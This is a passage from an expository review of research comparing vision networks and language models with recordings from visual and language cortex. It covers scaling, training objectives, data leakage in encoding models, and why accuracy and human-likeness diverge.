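Gokce and Schrimpf's controlled experiments support the same conclusion. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on several other image collections. After training on a larger version of ImageNet, the network's scores were close to those predicted by the curves from ImageNet and EcoSet. Training on Places365, about 1.8 million photographs of scenes such as landscapes and interiors, led to lower scores than the curves predicted for that amount of data. Training on more than a million handwritten digits barely raised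 its scores.

Children's experience is less varied than a collection of web photographs, since they see the same rooms, toys and people every day. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on 868 hours of video from head cameras worn by 34 children aged about five months to five years. This is roughly as much as a child sees in three months.

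The Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) is a network that learns to predict a video frame from one a fraction of a second earlier. It receives the whole earlier frame but only 10% of the later one, in small scattered patches. The earlier frame shows what the objects look like, and the patches show how they have moved, so the network has to combine the two to fill in the rest.

Aw and colleagues trained ZWM and V-JEPA2, a video network that predicts its own representations of hidden parts of a video, on the children's recordings. They compared each with a version trained on its standard dataset, using human fMRI and neural recordings from macaques and averaging over higher visual areas such as V4 and IT. Training on the children's videos lowered V-JEPA2's best neural predictivity by 10.4%, but ZWM's by only 2.1% with 170 million parameters and 1.5% with a billion. V-JEPA2's drop grew from 3.4% in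 V1 to 16.2% in the highest ventral areas, while ZWM's stayed small throughout.

Varied visual data seems to matter less if the training task makes good use of ordinary experience. But the two networks' standard datasets differ, and V-JEPA2 may have lost more partly because its standard dataset was larger or better. Like DINOv3, ZWM matched early visual areas sooner than later ones.

### The training objective

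Networks don't need labels to predict visual cortex well. When Gokce and Schrimpf trained ResNets with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no labels, neural predictivity again approached a plateau while error-pattern agreement kept rising. Training without labels let a small vision transformer reach a given score in far fewer steps, but a 50-layer ResNet learned at about the same speed either way. When labels are used, they don't need to be detailed, as Mehta and Bonner showed with their coarse classes.

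A poor choice of training task can lower a network's score, but several good tasks lead to about the same score. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, an earlier study by Conwell's group from 2021, compared 72 networks with human fMRI from 16 visual regions. Architecture made little difference, but the training task had clear effects, and networks that had learned to categorise pictures or had learned without labels did relatively well. Gokce and Schrimpf compared only those kinds of training, so the two results are compatible even though they seem to disagree about how much the objective matters.

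Most networks learn by backpropagation, which uses a single error at the last layer to adjust all the others. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain could send such precise error signals back through every stage. Yerxa and colleagues tested an alternative in which each stage of a network has its own objective and no error signal passes between stages. They used three stages of AlexNet to represent V1, V2 and V4, and trained them on short videos made by panning and zooming across ImageNet photographs.

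Their objective rewards each stage for keeping the frames of one video close together and different videos far apart:

1. The stage produces a vector for each frame, and the researchers scale it to length 1.
2. They average the vectors of one video into a centroid. If the vectors all point the same way, the centroid has length 1. The more they differ, the shorter it is.
3. They put the centroids of many videos side by side in a table C and maximise its nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values.

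Suppose there are only two videos. If both centroids have length 1 and are at right angles, the nuclear norm is 1 + 1 = 2. If they have length 1 but point in the same direction, the norm is √2, or about 1.41, because the network doesn't distinguish the videos. If they are at right angles but have length 0.5, the norm is 1, because the network's response changes too much within each video.

The task also gets harder at each stage. The first stage averages over two frames, the second over four and the third over eight. Each stage also covers a larger part of the picture than the one before, which roughly matches the brain, where neurons in later areas respond to larger regions.

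Yerxa and colleagues tested their network against macaque recordings from V1, V2 and V4. In all three areas, it predicted neurons better than an AlexNet trained on labels in the usual way, and about as well as one given adversarial training, which uses pictures with small changes designed to cause mistakes and requires much more computation. When they let error signals pass between the stages, the scores fell slightly. Their network was substantially less accurate on ImageNet, but classifiers built on its V2 stage made more human-like errors on distorted pictures than the comparison networks did. They did not test IT, where prediction is hardest, and they used only one fairly old architecture.

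Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, did include higher visual areas. They started from predictive coding, a theory in which each level of the brain predicts its input and learns from the difference between the prediction and the actual input. In their main network, each level learns from videos to predict its own future input, again without error signals from other levels.

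They compared the network with human fMRI responses to 515 photographs, using representational similarity analysis (RSA) with fitted weights. Across seven visual regions, the network significantly outperformed ResNet-50 and a small ConvNeXt in 7 of 14 comparisons and never did significantly worse. It also did much better than PredNet, an earlier network based on the same theory, which they had trained on the same videos and matched in size.

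Local learning does not seem to be the reason for the high scores, because versions of the network trained with ordinary backpropagation also matched or beat the two standard networks in most comparisons. The experiment does show that a network can reach this level without backpropagation. Two versions that stayed closer to the classic theory, subtracting each prediction from the input before passing it on, did worse. They did well in early visual cortex but poorly in higher areas, and lost 21 of 28 comparisons with the standard networks. The standard networks learned from labelled photographs and the new ones from videos, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

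### Differences between recordings and measures

Some of these studies used recordings of single neurons in monkeys and others used fMRI in people, so their scores are hard to compare. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) addressed this by testing more than 600 networks on eight datasets with the same procedure. The datasets included electrode recordings from macaques, as well as fMRI, MEG and electroencephalography (EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp) from people.

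Neural predictivity levelled off in every kind of recording, so the plateau is not limited to monkeys or to Brain-Score's artificial pictures. Adding training data again helped more than adding parameters. The plateau was higher for fMRI and for electrodes in the brain than for MEG and EEG, even after correction for noise, though errors in the estimated noise ceilings may explain some of the difference. Training networks partly on brain recordings raised the scores moderately in most cases.

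The largest gains came from using more brain data to fit the regression between a network and the recordings, rather than from changing the network's training. Gokce and colleagues found that predictions improved by about the same amount each time this data doubled. Part of the unexplained half of the variance in IT may therefore remain because there are too few recordings for the regression to find the best weights. Scores also rise with the amount of data, so a network that scores higher on a larger dataset isn't necessarily better.

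Raugel and colleagues report that larger networks are more brain-like, while Gokce and Schrimpf emphasise that the benefit of size levels off. The findings partly agree, because Raugel and colleagues' DINOv3 scores also rose more slowly with each increase in size. Differences between brain regions explain some of the disagreement, since much of the DINOv3 gain was in prefrontal regions that Brain-Score's vision benchmarks don't cover.

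Results for V1 depend even more on the recordings. Aw and colleagues report that ZWM approached the noise ceiling in early visual cortex early in training. But in the single-neuron data that Yerxa and colleagues used, filters designed by hand to respond to edges of particular widths and angles predicted V1 substantially better than any of the trained networks. Networks trained on labels predicted V1 only modestly better than networks with random weights. A network may predict the pooled response of an fMRI voxel well without matching single cells. The single-neuron experiment also used images of textures and noise, while the others used natural photographs.

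The benefit of adversarial training may also depend on which brain areas are measured. It clearly improved predictions of V1 and V2 in the comparison by Yerxa and colleagues. When Gokce and Schrimpf briefly trained their ResNets this way, alignment improved only as much as expected from the curve they had already fitted to ordinary training. However, they averaged over several areas and used a different form of adversarial training, either of which could hide a special benefit for early visual areas.

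The measure itself can also make networks look more alike than they are. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found that the dimensions they shared were also the most similar to human fMRI responses. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. This would explain why so many training choices lead to nearly the same score. Mineault points out, however, that such methods can miss many smaller dimensions that differ between networks and brains.

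Regression on thousands of units can also hide differences between networks, because even random features can then predict a neuron fairly well. When Yerxa and colleagues limited the regression to a few units for each neuron, trained networks outperformed untrained ones more clearly. In V1, the random network predicted nearly as well as the label-trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of units.

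## Do language models predict activity in language cortex, and does the result survive controls?

Language models learn by predicting text. Most are transformers, networks in which each layer updates every word's vector by mixing in information from other words. A unidirectional model such as GPT-2 uses only the preceding words and learns to predict the next one. A bidirectional model such as BERT uses the words on both sides and learns to fill in missing ones. In both kinds, the vector for "bank" depends on its context, whereas older static embeddings such as GloVe have one vector per word.

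In the most cited comparison of these models with the brain, Martin Schrimpf and others (2021) fitted encoding models from 43 language models to three older datasets. People had read short passages (Pereira), read single sentences (Fedorenko) or listened to stories (Blank). *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, predicted brain activity best, and on one dataset it explained 100% of the variance that the noise ceiling allows. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. Even untrained transformers with random weights did surprisingly well.

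The usual measure of next-word prediction is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and n is the number of words. A model that gives every actual word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were always choosing among 20 equally likely words. Lower is better.

Schrimpf and others took the link with perplexity as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. On this view, which is a version of predictive coding, training a model to predict the next word makes it brain-like because the brain does the same task. They also suggested that the transformer architecture itself might make a model's computations more brain-like, since untrained transformers predicted brain activity so well.

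### Size, amount of training and instructions

Larger language models usually predict brain activity better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies. In one of them, by Antonello and others, each doubling of model size raised accuracy by about the same amount. But larger models also have longer vectors, which give the regression more variables to fit with, whether or not those variables mean anything. When Lin and others controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and vector length, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

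Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests such as "summarise this article", has a less certain effect. Aw and others studied 25 models and found that instruction tuning improved the match with brain data by 6% on average, but Gao and others found no significant benefit when they compared models of the same size.

A possible objection to using language models as models of the brain is that they learn from far more text than any person hears. Hosseini and others trained GPT-2 on 100 million words, an amount closer to what a child might hear while growing up. The model reached nearly the maximum match with brain data, and further improvements in next-word prediction did not raise the match. However, Hadidi and colleagues list this study and the one on instruction tuning among those that used a flawed way of splitting the data, so both results need repeating.

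Badr AlKhamissi and others (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, also found that the match stops improving. Correlations with the language network peaked fairly early in training, while the models' performance kept improving, as the science journalist Mordechai Rorvig reports in *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*. The models seem to learn most of what they share with the language network by that point.

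Early language models predicted activity in both hemispheres of the brain about equally well, which was odd because the left hemisphere is dominant for language. Larger and better models predict the left hemisphere better than the right. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) investigates why. The study followed OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, through ten stages of training, from a billion tokens (words or parts of words) to about four trillion. It compared the model with the average fMRI responses of 49 English speakers who had listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*.

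The left hemisphere's lead emerged abruptly, during the same part of training when OLMo-2 learned to distinguish grammatical sentences like "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" from ungrammatical ones like "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" The lead did not follow the model's progress in arithmetic, matching brackets, school science or commonsense reasoning. The result held for two other models, and for French and Chinese listeners. The shared timing doesn't prove that learning grammar causes the lead, but general improvement is an unlikely explanation because the lead did not follow the other skills.

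### Do models and brains process words in the same order?

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) applied the temporal score from the DINOv3 study to language. Three people listened to ten hours of audiobooks during MEG recording, and the researchers gave the text to 22 language models. They ran the regression in reverse, predicting the activity of nine layers from the brain recordings at each moment around a word.

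Deeper layers best matched later brain responses. The temporal score, which is the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match, was 0.99 for the average of nine unidirectional models. Two recurrent models, which process text step by step instead of comparing all the words with one another, showed the same order, but untrained models did not.

Scores were higher for larger models and longer contexts. In a family of models trained on the same data, the score rose from a statistically non-significant 0.44 with 14 million parameters to 0.96 with 12 billion. Another model scored 0.19 when given each word without context and 0.93 with 1,000 words of context, although the increase slowed considerably beyond about 50 words.

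These correlations are less precise than they look. Each is based on only nine layers, which are not independent because each layer builds on the one before. With only three listeners, it is also hard to estimate how much people differ. Still, random timing would not produce the same order in so many models.

The order does not seem to depend on successful prediction. Raugel and colleagues split the words into four groups by how well Llama 3 could predict them. The score was 0.92 for the most predictable words and 0.83 for the most surprising ones, and the timing of the layers did not differ significantly between these two groups. If the match came only from successful predictions, it should have disappeared for the surprising words.

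### The language of the training text

Most studies use English text, English speakers and models trained mostly on English. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared the models with fMRI recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. The main comparison is between LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2, which have the same architecture and size. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English, while about 55% of Baichuan2's was Chinese. The table shows their correlations with the brain data as a share of the noise ceiling, along with those of XLM-R, a multilingual model:

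| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

A different laboratory scanned the speakers of each language, so the columns are hard to compare. The ceilings are probably too low because they come from correlations between listeners. Neither problem can explain why LLaMA-2 predicts brain activity better than Baichuan2 in English listeners but worse in Chinese listeners.

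Guo and colleagues also report that scores are lower when the grammar of the listeners' language is less like that of the model's main language, especially in a frontal area associated with syntax. They acknowledge that this is little more than a hypothesis, because the study covers only three languages.

Some of what the models share with the brain carries over between languages. Andrea Gregor de Varda and others used multilingual models to study speakers of 21 languages. Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026) reports that their encoding models, fitted on some languages, also predicted brain responses in languages left out of the fitting. An encoding model that relied on the sounds or word order of one language would be unlikely to transfer this way.

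### How shuffled splits leak information

An encoding model has to prove itself on new data, but text comes in sequences, and so do brain recordings. Suppose a person reads two passages of four sentences, and one voxel responds as follows:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage about bees | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Passage about volcanoes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

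A shuffled split assigns sentences to the training and test sets at random. If the second bee sentence and the third volcano sentence are in the test set, their neighbours are still in the training set. Averaging the neighbours' values gives (5 + 7)/2 = 6 for the bee sentence and (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for the volcano sentence. Both predictions are exactly right, even though they use no information about the sentences' words or meaning.

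A contiguous split keeps all the sentences of a passage in the same set. If the bee passage is in the test set, its sentences have no neighbours in the training set, and the best guess for all four is the average volcano response, which is 2. To do better, a model has to capture something the two passages have in common.

Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the text, such as the slow blood response and scanner drift. A language model's vectors for neighbouring sentences are also similar, because the model processes each sentence with the earlier ones as context. If the sentences are shuffled before being split into training and test sets, the regression can therefore use this similarity to predict a test response from training responses recorded around the same time.

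In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with a model that contains no language, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). The model gives each sentence a vector with one entry for every sentence in the dataset. The entry for the sentence itself is the largest, the entries for its neighbours in the passage are smaller, and all the others are zero. In the two passages above, the second bee sentence might get (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of this vector with the third bee sentence's vector is 0.25, and with any volcano sentence's vector it is 0.

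Under shuffled splits, OASM predicted the Pereira data better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for about 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 63% in the other.

The ranking of GPT2-XL's layers also reversed. The early and late layers did best and the middle ones worst with shuffled splits, but the middle layers did best with contiguous splits. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Leakage affected the layers' scores by different amounts, so any conclusion about which layer is most brain-like could change with the split.

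### What remains under contiguous splits

In the later study, Hadidi and colleagues repeated the main 2021 comparisons on all three datasets, using 36 of the original models and eight newer ones. Under contiguous splits, where OASM scores zero by design, GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed significantly above zero. Language models therefore do predict activity in language cortex.

But several of the original conclusions did not hold up. Unidirectional transformers no longer consistently beat bidirectional ones. Part of their earlier lead came from the common shortcut of representing a whole sentence by the vector of its last token. With this shortcut, unidirectional models were significantly better in 51% of the pairwise comparisons on the Pereira data, even with contiguous splits. When the researchers averaged or summed the vectors of all the tokens instead, the share fell below 10%.

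Among models that use context, lower perplexity was also not reliably associated with better brain predictions on any of the three datasets. The link with next-word prediction remained only when the comparison included static embeddings, which predict both upcoming words and brain activity poorly.

Next, the researchers asked how much of GPT2-XL's success simple features could explain. They used the position of a sentence or word in the text, the word rate (how many words occur in each recording sample) and, for the Pereira data, GloVe vectors. To measure the overlap, they compared the variance explained (R²) by the simple features, by the language model and by both together:

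overlap = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_LM

Suppose a language model explains 10% of the variance, simple features explain 9%, and both together explain 10.5%. The language model adds only 1.5 percentage points to the simple features, so they account for 85% of the variance it explains (1 − 0.015/0.10). The measured overlap was over 85% for the Pereira data, over 80% for Fedorenko and nearly 100% for Blank. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions in only 3.4% of voxels in the Pereira data and 4.7% of electrodes in the Fedorenko data. Three other language models gave similar results.

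Position and word rate also accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained, so its success is not evidence that the transformer architecture is brain-like. According to Feghhi and colleagues, random weights can carry this information because GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to its input, which gives sentences at the same place in a passage similar vectors. Its first layer also tends to add a small positive amount to every token, and these amounts add up to a measure of sentence length when the researchers sum the tokens of a sentence.

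The brain may respond to more than word position even when the overlap is large. In the Fedorenko data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. Both word position and a model that represents the meaning predict this rise. Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations, and conclude that the Pereira data are poorly suited to finding out which linguistic features drive the predictions.

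### How far does the criticism reach?

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, who works with encoding models of language, reviewed an earlier version of this study, titled *Illusions of Alignment*. In *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase called it "unequivocally correct" about the methodological errors but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. In a spot check of well-known papers from several laboratories, most already used contiguous splits or tested on a separate story. Many fMRI studies have also controlled for word rate and similar features since 2016.

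In the published version, Hadidi and colleagues found eight studies with shuffled splits, but only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets had them. They state that their study is not a blanket critique of the field.

Nastase also called the three datasets "oddball". They have only five to ten participants each, and two use short, simple texts. The 2021 study and the reanalysis also looked only at voxels that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. Nastase suggested that such voxels may be active throughout every sentence and vary little with its meaning, which would leave a language model little to predict.

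The link with next-word prediction appears in some larger datasets. Caucheteux and King found it in fMRI and MEG recordings of about 100 people each, and Antonello and Huth found it in a few people who had each listened to five hours of stories. However, Pasquiou and others found it only within types of model, not across them, and Caucheteux and King found that brain predictions can stop improving during training while next-word prediction keeps improving. Hadidi and colleagues call the wider literature mixed but leaning positive.

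Parra (2025) defends the result on different grounds in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*. Parra tested 19 language models on the Pereira data and found that the correlations vanished for similar transformers trained on protein sequences. The language models' correlations survived when Parra compressed the brain recordings to 50 dimensions, but dropped sharply when the models had no information about word position.

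The protein result shows that not every trained transformer predicts brain activity well. It does not show that language models succeed because of grammar or meaning in context, since word meanings alone could also separate them from protein models. The drop without position information may even support the critics, who had argued that position explains much of the score on this same dataset. Compressing the brain data also doesn't answer the objection from Lin and others, which is about the length of the models' vectors.

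### A stricter set of tests

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, published a reanalysis in May 2026 that goes further than removing leakage. The framework, called L-PACT, uses three datasets of electrode or MEG recordings and has four gates:

1. **Prediction.** The model's vectors must predict new recordings better than simple baselines and better than every "severe control". These controls include random vectors that are equally long or equally smooth over time, and the model's own vectors shifted to the wrong moments.
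2. **Relations.** The pattern of matches across recording sites must resemble the pattern between one brain and another.
3. **Mechanism.** Removing a particular property from the vectors must worsen predictions at the sites where that property should matter.
4. **Reliability.** The score must come close to the level at which brain recordings agree with one another.

None of the 146 candidate results passed, and in every case a control explained the apparent match. But when Jia ignored the severe controls, 196 of 414 comparisons beat the simple baselines.

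L-PACT's final rule requires a result to pass all four gates, survive the controls and replicate. If a truly brain-like model had an 80% chance of meeting each of these six conditions independently, it would meet all of them only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). But no candidate passed any of the gates, so this strictness isn't the main reason for the negative result.

The data are a bigger problem. Jia used processed versions of existing recordings and model vectors. Of the 414 predictive comparisons, 378 came from a single MEG dataset, and only one of its runs could be used for the relations gate. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with the brain data to begin with. Most encoding studies find positive correlations easily, so the processing may have removed much of the signal that language models normally predict.

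Jia checked that the method can detect known structure. An artificial signal passed all four gates, and the recordings contained detectable responses to the onset of words. In one dataset, response patterns also matched between two recording runs. In a second dataset, a comparison between different people did not pass. These checks make a complete failure of the method unlikely, but they don't show that signals related to meaning survived the processing. L-PACT is therefore more useful as a list of controls for future studies than for drawing conclusions about language models.

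### Robust prediction without a matching hierarchy

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) accept that the predictions are real and ask what produces them. They used the same recordings of English, Chinese and French listeners as Guo and colleagues and divided the brain into 416 regions. They fitted encoding models on some segments of the audiobook and used them to predict brain activity during another. BERT models predicted activity in much the same regions in all three languages, including areas outside the classical language network and below the cortex.

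Yang and colleagues found little sign that the layers of a language model mirror the stages of processing in the brain. If they did, deeper layers should best predict areas further along the hierarchy, but the map of well-predicted regions hardly changed from layer to layer. BERT's vectors also did not consistently predict activity better than static embeddings, although they explained some variance that the static ones did not.

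Surprisal and intrinsic dimensionality, two popular explanations for why some layers predict brain activity better than others, also failed because neither followed the rise and fall of prediction accuracy across layers. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in context, so it is high for unexpected words. Intrinsic dimensionality is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's vectors vary, and it falls when a layer compresses its information.

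These findings do not necessarily contradict the orderly timing that Raugel and colleagues reported, because the two studies measured different things. MEG can detect a sequence that unfolds within half a second, but the much slower fMRI signal could miss it. Yang and colleagues also relied mainly on bidirectional models, which had much lower temporal scores in the MEG study. The fMRI result therefore weakens the claim that layers correspond to brain areas more than the claim that layers follow the order of brain activity over time.

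### Who did what to whom

In ordinary stories, sentences that differ in meaning nearly always contain different words, so a model can predict brain activity well by tracking the words alone. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote 108 sentences to separate meaning from word choice, in six groups of 18. The sentences in each group share most of their words. One group includes "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

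*Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports on 30 people who read each sentence four times in a 7-tesla scanner. The researchers scanned 39 people but excluded nine for moving or failing attention checks. They lowered the pass mark for these checks from the planned 75% to 70%, which kept one more person in the sample.

The researchers then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare similarities in brain activity with similarities in four kinds of model. The simplest averages the static vectors of the words and ignores their order. The second kind is the transformer, and the researchers averaged the correlations from five of them. A graph model represents each sentence as a network of concepts and relations. A hybrid model uses GPT-4 to label each word's role, such as actor or recipient, and then compares the vectors of words that have the same role.

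Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model had a positive correlation with the language network, and the transformers were no better than the word average. The 918 pairs within the groups gave a different picture:

| Model | Correlation with the language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
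| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

A negative correlation means that sentences with especially similar representations in a model tend to produce less similar brain activity. Averaging word vectors leads to a negative correlation because it gives two sentences with swapped roles nearly identical representations. Transformers separate such sentences better, but still not enough.

The last column comes from 502 other people who rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The transformers did well on this comparison, and GPT-4 did best when asked for ratings directly, with a correlation of 0.838. Fodor and colleagues therefore claim that the models' sentence vectors are organised differently from the brain's responses, not that language models fail to understand who did what to whom.

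Even this claim needs caution. Within the groups, people's own ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data, less than the hybrid model had. Either the scans capture something other than the meaning people have in mind when they rate sentences, or they are too noisy to show that meaning. The graph model also had its highest correlation in visual cortex, which suggests that the appearance of the sentences played some part, although controlling for activity there did not change the order of the models.

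A reviewer of *When word order matters* objected to averaging over transformers with different designs and training. The individual results are similar, with negative correlations for four of the five transformers. In a separate analysis of Llama 3, however, two early layers had slightly positive correlations. Unlike RSA, an encoding model could give more weight to the dimensions that carry roles, so the same transformers might do better on that test. The hybrid model's success also suggests that language models carry role information, since it gets its roles from one.

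### Next words, word meanings or confounds?

The idea that models match the brain because both predict the next word has the least support. Even when models that predict words better also match the brain better, there may be another reason. Antonello and Huth argue that a model has to discover many features of language to predict words well, and that these features help predict brain activity whether or not the brain also predicts the next word. Their account fits the finding that brain scores stop rising while next-word prediction still improves. It also fits the success of bidirectional models at predicting brain activity, since they aren't trained to predict the next word. Merlin and Toneva also found that part of the match in language regions remains after controlling for word-level information and next-word accuracy.

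People may still anticipate words, but these results show that comparing the brain scores of different models is a poor way to find out. Nastase and others (2026) accept that a good encoding model does not establish a shared algorithm, but suggest that language models and brains may follow the same computational principles. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, replies that this conclusion is hard to reconcile with their caveat.

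Word meaning explains much of language models' success at predicting activity in language cortex, since static embeddings predict much of the same activity and encoding models transfer between languages that share few words or sounds. Context improves the predictions by an amount that depends on the dataset and the model. The left hemisphere's lead and the effect of context length on timing suggest that context contributes some grammatical information and some information from earlier words.

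Confounds probably account for most of the scores on the three datasets from 2021, and for nearly all of the Blank results. They explain the contrast between LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 less convincingly. Both models received the same text, with the same word rate and positions, yet each predicted brain activity better in listeners who spoke its main training language. Differences in how the models split Chinese and English words into tokens might contribute, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

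*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Finn, 2026) reports that 1 to 3% of the dimensions of a language model's vectors are enough to predict brain activity as well as the full vectors do, in three datasets of people listening to natural speech. For vectors with 1,600 entries, like GPT2-XL's, that would be 16 to 48 directions. The same directions also predicted activity in people whose data had not been used to find them and, less well, in other datasets. The directions that predicted brain activity were not the ones in which the model's vectors vary most.

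## Why do accuracy and human-likeness come apart?

Better object recognition no longer makes a vision network more like people, and by some measures the most accurate networks are less like people than older ones. Mineault recalls the neuroscientist Jim DiCarlo saying around 2018 that newer networks seemed to match the brain less well, and several groups have since found the same. On the odd-one-out task, ImageNet accuracy had almost no correlation with how well networks matched human judgments (0.099). On some other measures, similarity to people first rises with accuracy and then falls.

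### Predictions of IT and maps of what matters

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared the ImageNet accuracy of networks on the Brain-Score website with how well they predict activity in the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Predictions improved as accuracy rose to about 70%, where the networks explained roughly half of the variance, and worsened at higher accuracies.

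Most of Brain-Score's IT pictures look unlike the photographs in ImageNet, which could put modern networks at a disadvantage. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, therefore used neural recordings from monkeys looking at high-resolution colour photographs. The monkeys fixated on many different points in each photograph, so the recordings show which parts of it made a neuron respond. Across 135 networks, predictions of these responses again became worse as ImageNet accuracy rose. The data are detailed, but they come from only 95 neurons in two monkeys, and each monkey saw only 14 photographs. All the electrodes were in areas that respond strongly to faces, although the neurons also responded to other objects.

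The 2025 study repeated the test on hundreds of networks from TIMM, a public library of vision models, and again found a rise followed by a fall. It measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per photograph. Five people had also been tested on this version. About 30% of the networks matched human accuracy, and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019.

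Agreement between networks and people about which parts of a photograph matter shows a similar reversal. In the online game ClickMe, a player marks the parts of a photograph most useful for recognising the object, and a partner, the network VGG-16, tries to name the object from those parts alone, shown on a blank canvas. Averaging the marks across players gives a human importance map for each of 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

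*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared these maps with maps from 84 networks. A network's map shows how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect its decision. The score is the correlation between the network's map and the human map, divided by the correlation between maps from two halves of the human players (0.66). DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

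Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with Clicktionary, an earlier game in which both partners are people. Its players could not have learned to mark whatever helped VGG-16, as players in the later game might have. Fel and colleagues also found the trade-off in a timed experiment, where 199 people saw only some of the important pixels and had 550 milliseconds to decide whether the picture showed an animal.

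### Perceptual similarity peaks early

An earlier paper, *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022), used a dataset in which people see a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, such as one blurred and one recoloured, and choose the version that looks closer to the original. A network's choice is the version whose representations are closer to those of the original, and its perceptual score measures how well its choices agree with people's.

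The possible range of perceptual scores is narrow. An untrained network scores 64.3, and disagreement between people limits the score to 73.9, so a difference of one or two points is substantial. Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks on small versions of the ImageNet photographs and found that all the modern networks with standard settings did worse than AlexNet, a network from 2012 that scores 68.9. An 18-layer ResNet had an accuracy of 52.0% and a perceptual score of 68.5, while the more accurate EfficientNet-B5 (66.3%) had a perceptual score of 67.2.

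Making the networks smaller improved their perceptual scores up to a point. A ResNet with only six layers scored 69.1, but shallower ones had both lower accuracy and lower perceptual scores. Above the level of accuracy at which perceptual scores peaked, the correlation between accuracy and perceptual score was −0.84.

Training time had a similar effect. Large ResNets reached their best perceptual scores within a few epochs (passes through the training pictures), when they recognised only about a fifth of the objects. Stopping a 200-layer ResNet early raised its score from 67.6 to 69.5. Scores also rose and then fell when the researchers varied the networks' width or the penalty on large weights, but not when they varied label smoothing or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

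Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, found much the same in vision transformers. They used 25 photographs with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and correlated how much each distortion changed a network's output with how bad it looked to people. Agreement was lower in larger networks and in those that saw each training picture more often. Stronger data augmentation, which alters the training pictures, and techniques that discourage overfitting also reduced agreement. Training on ten times as many different pictures made little difference when the total number of pictures seen stayed the same.

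### What labels leave open

Training on labels hardly constrains which categories lie close together. Suppose two networks have two units each in their last hidden layer and sort photographs into four categories:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Wolf | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| Canoe | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Truck | (−2, −1) | (−2, −1) |

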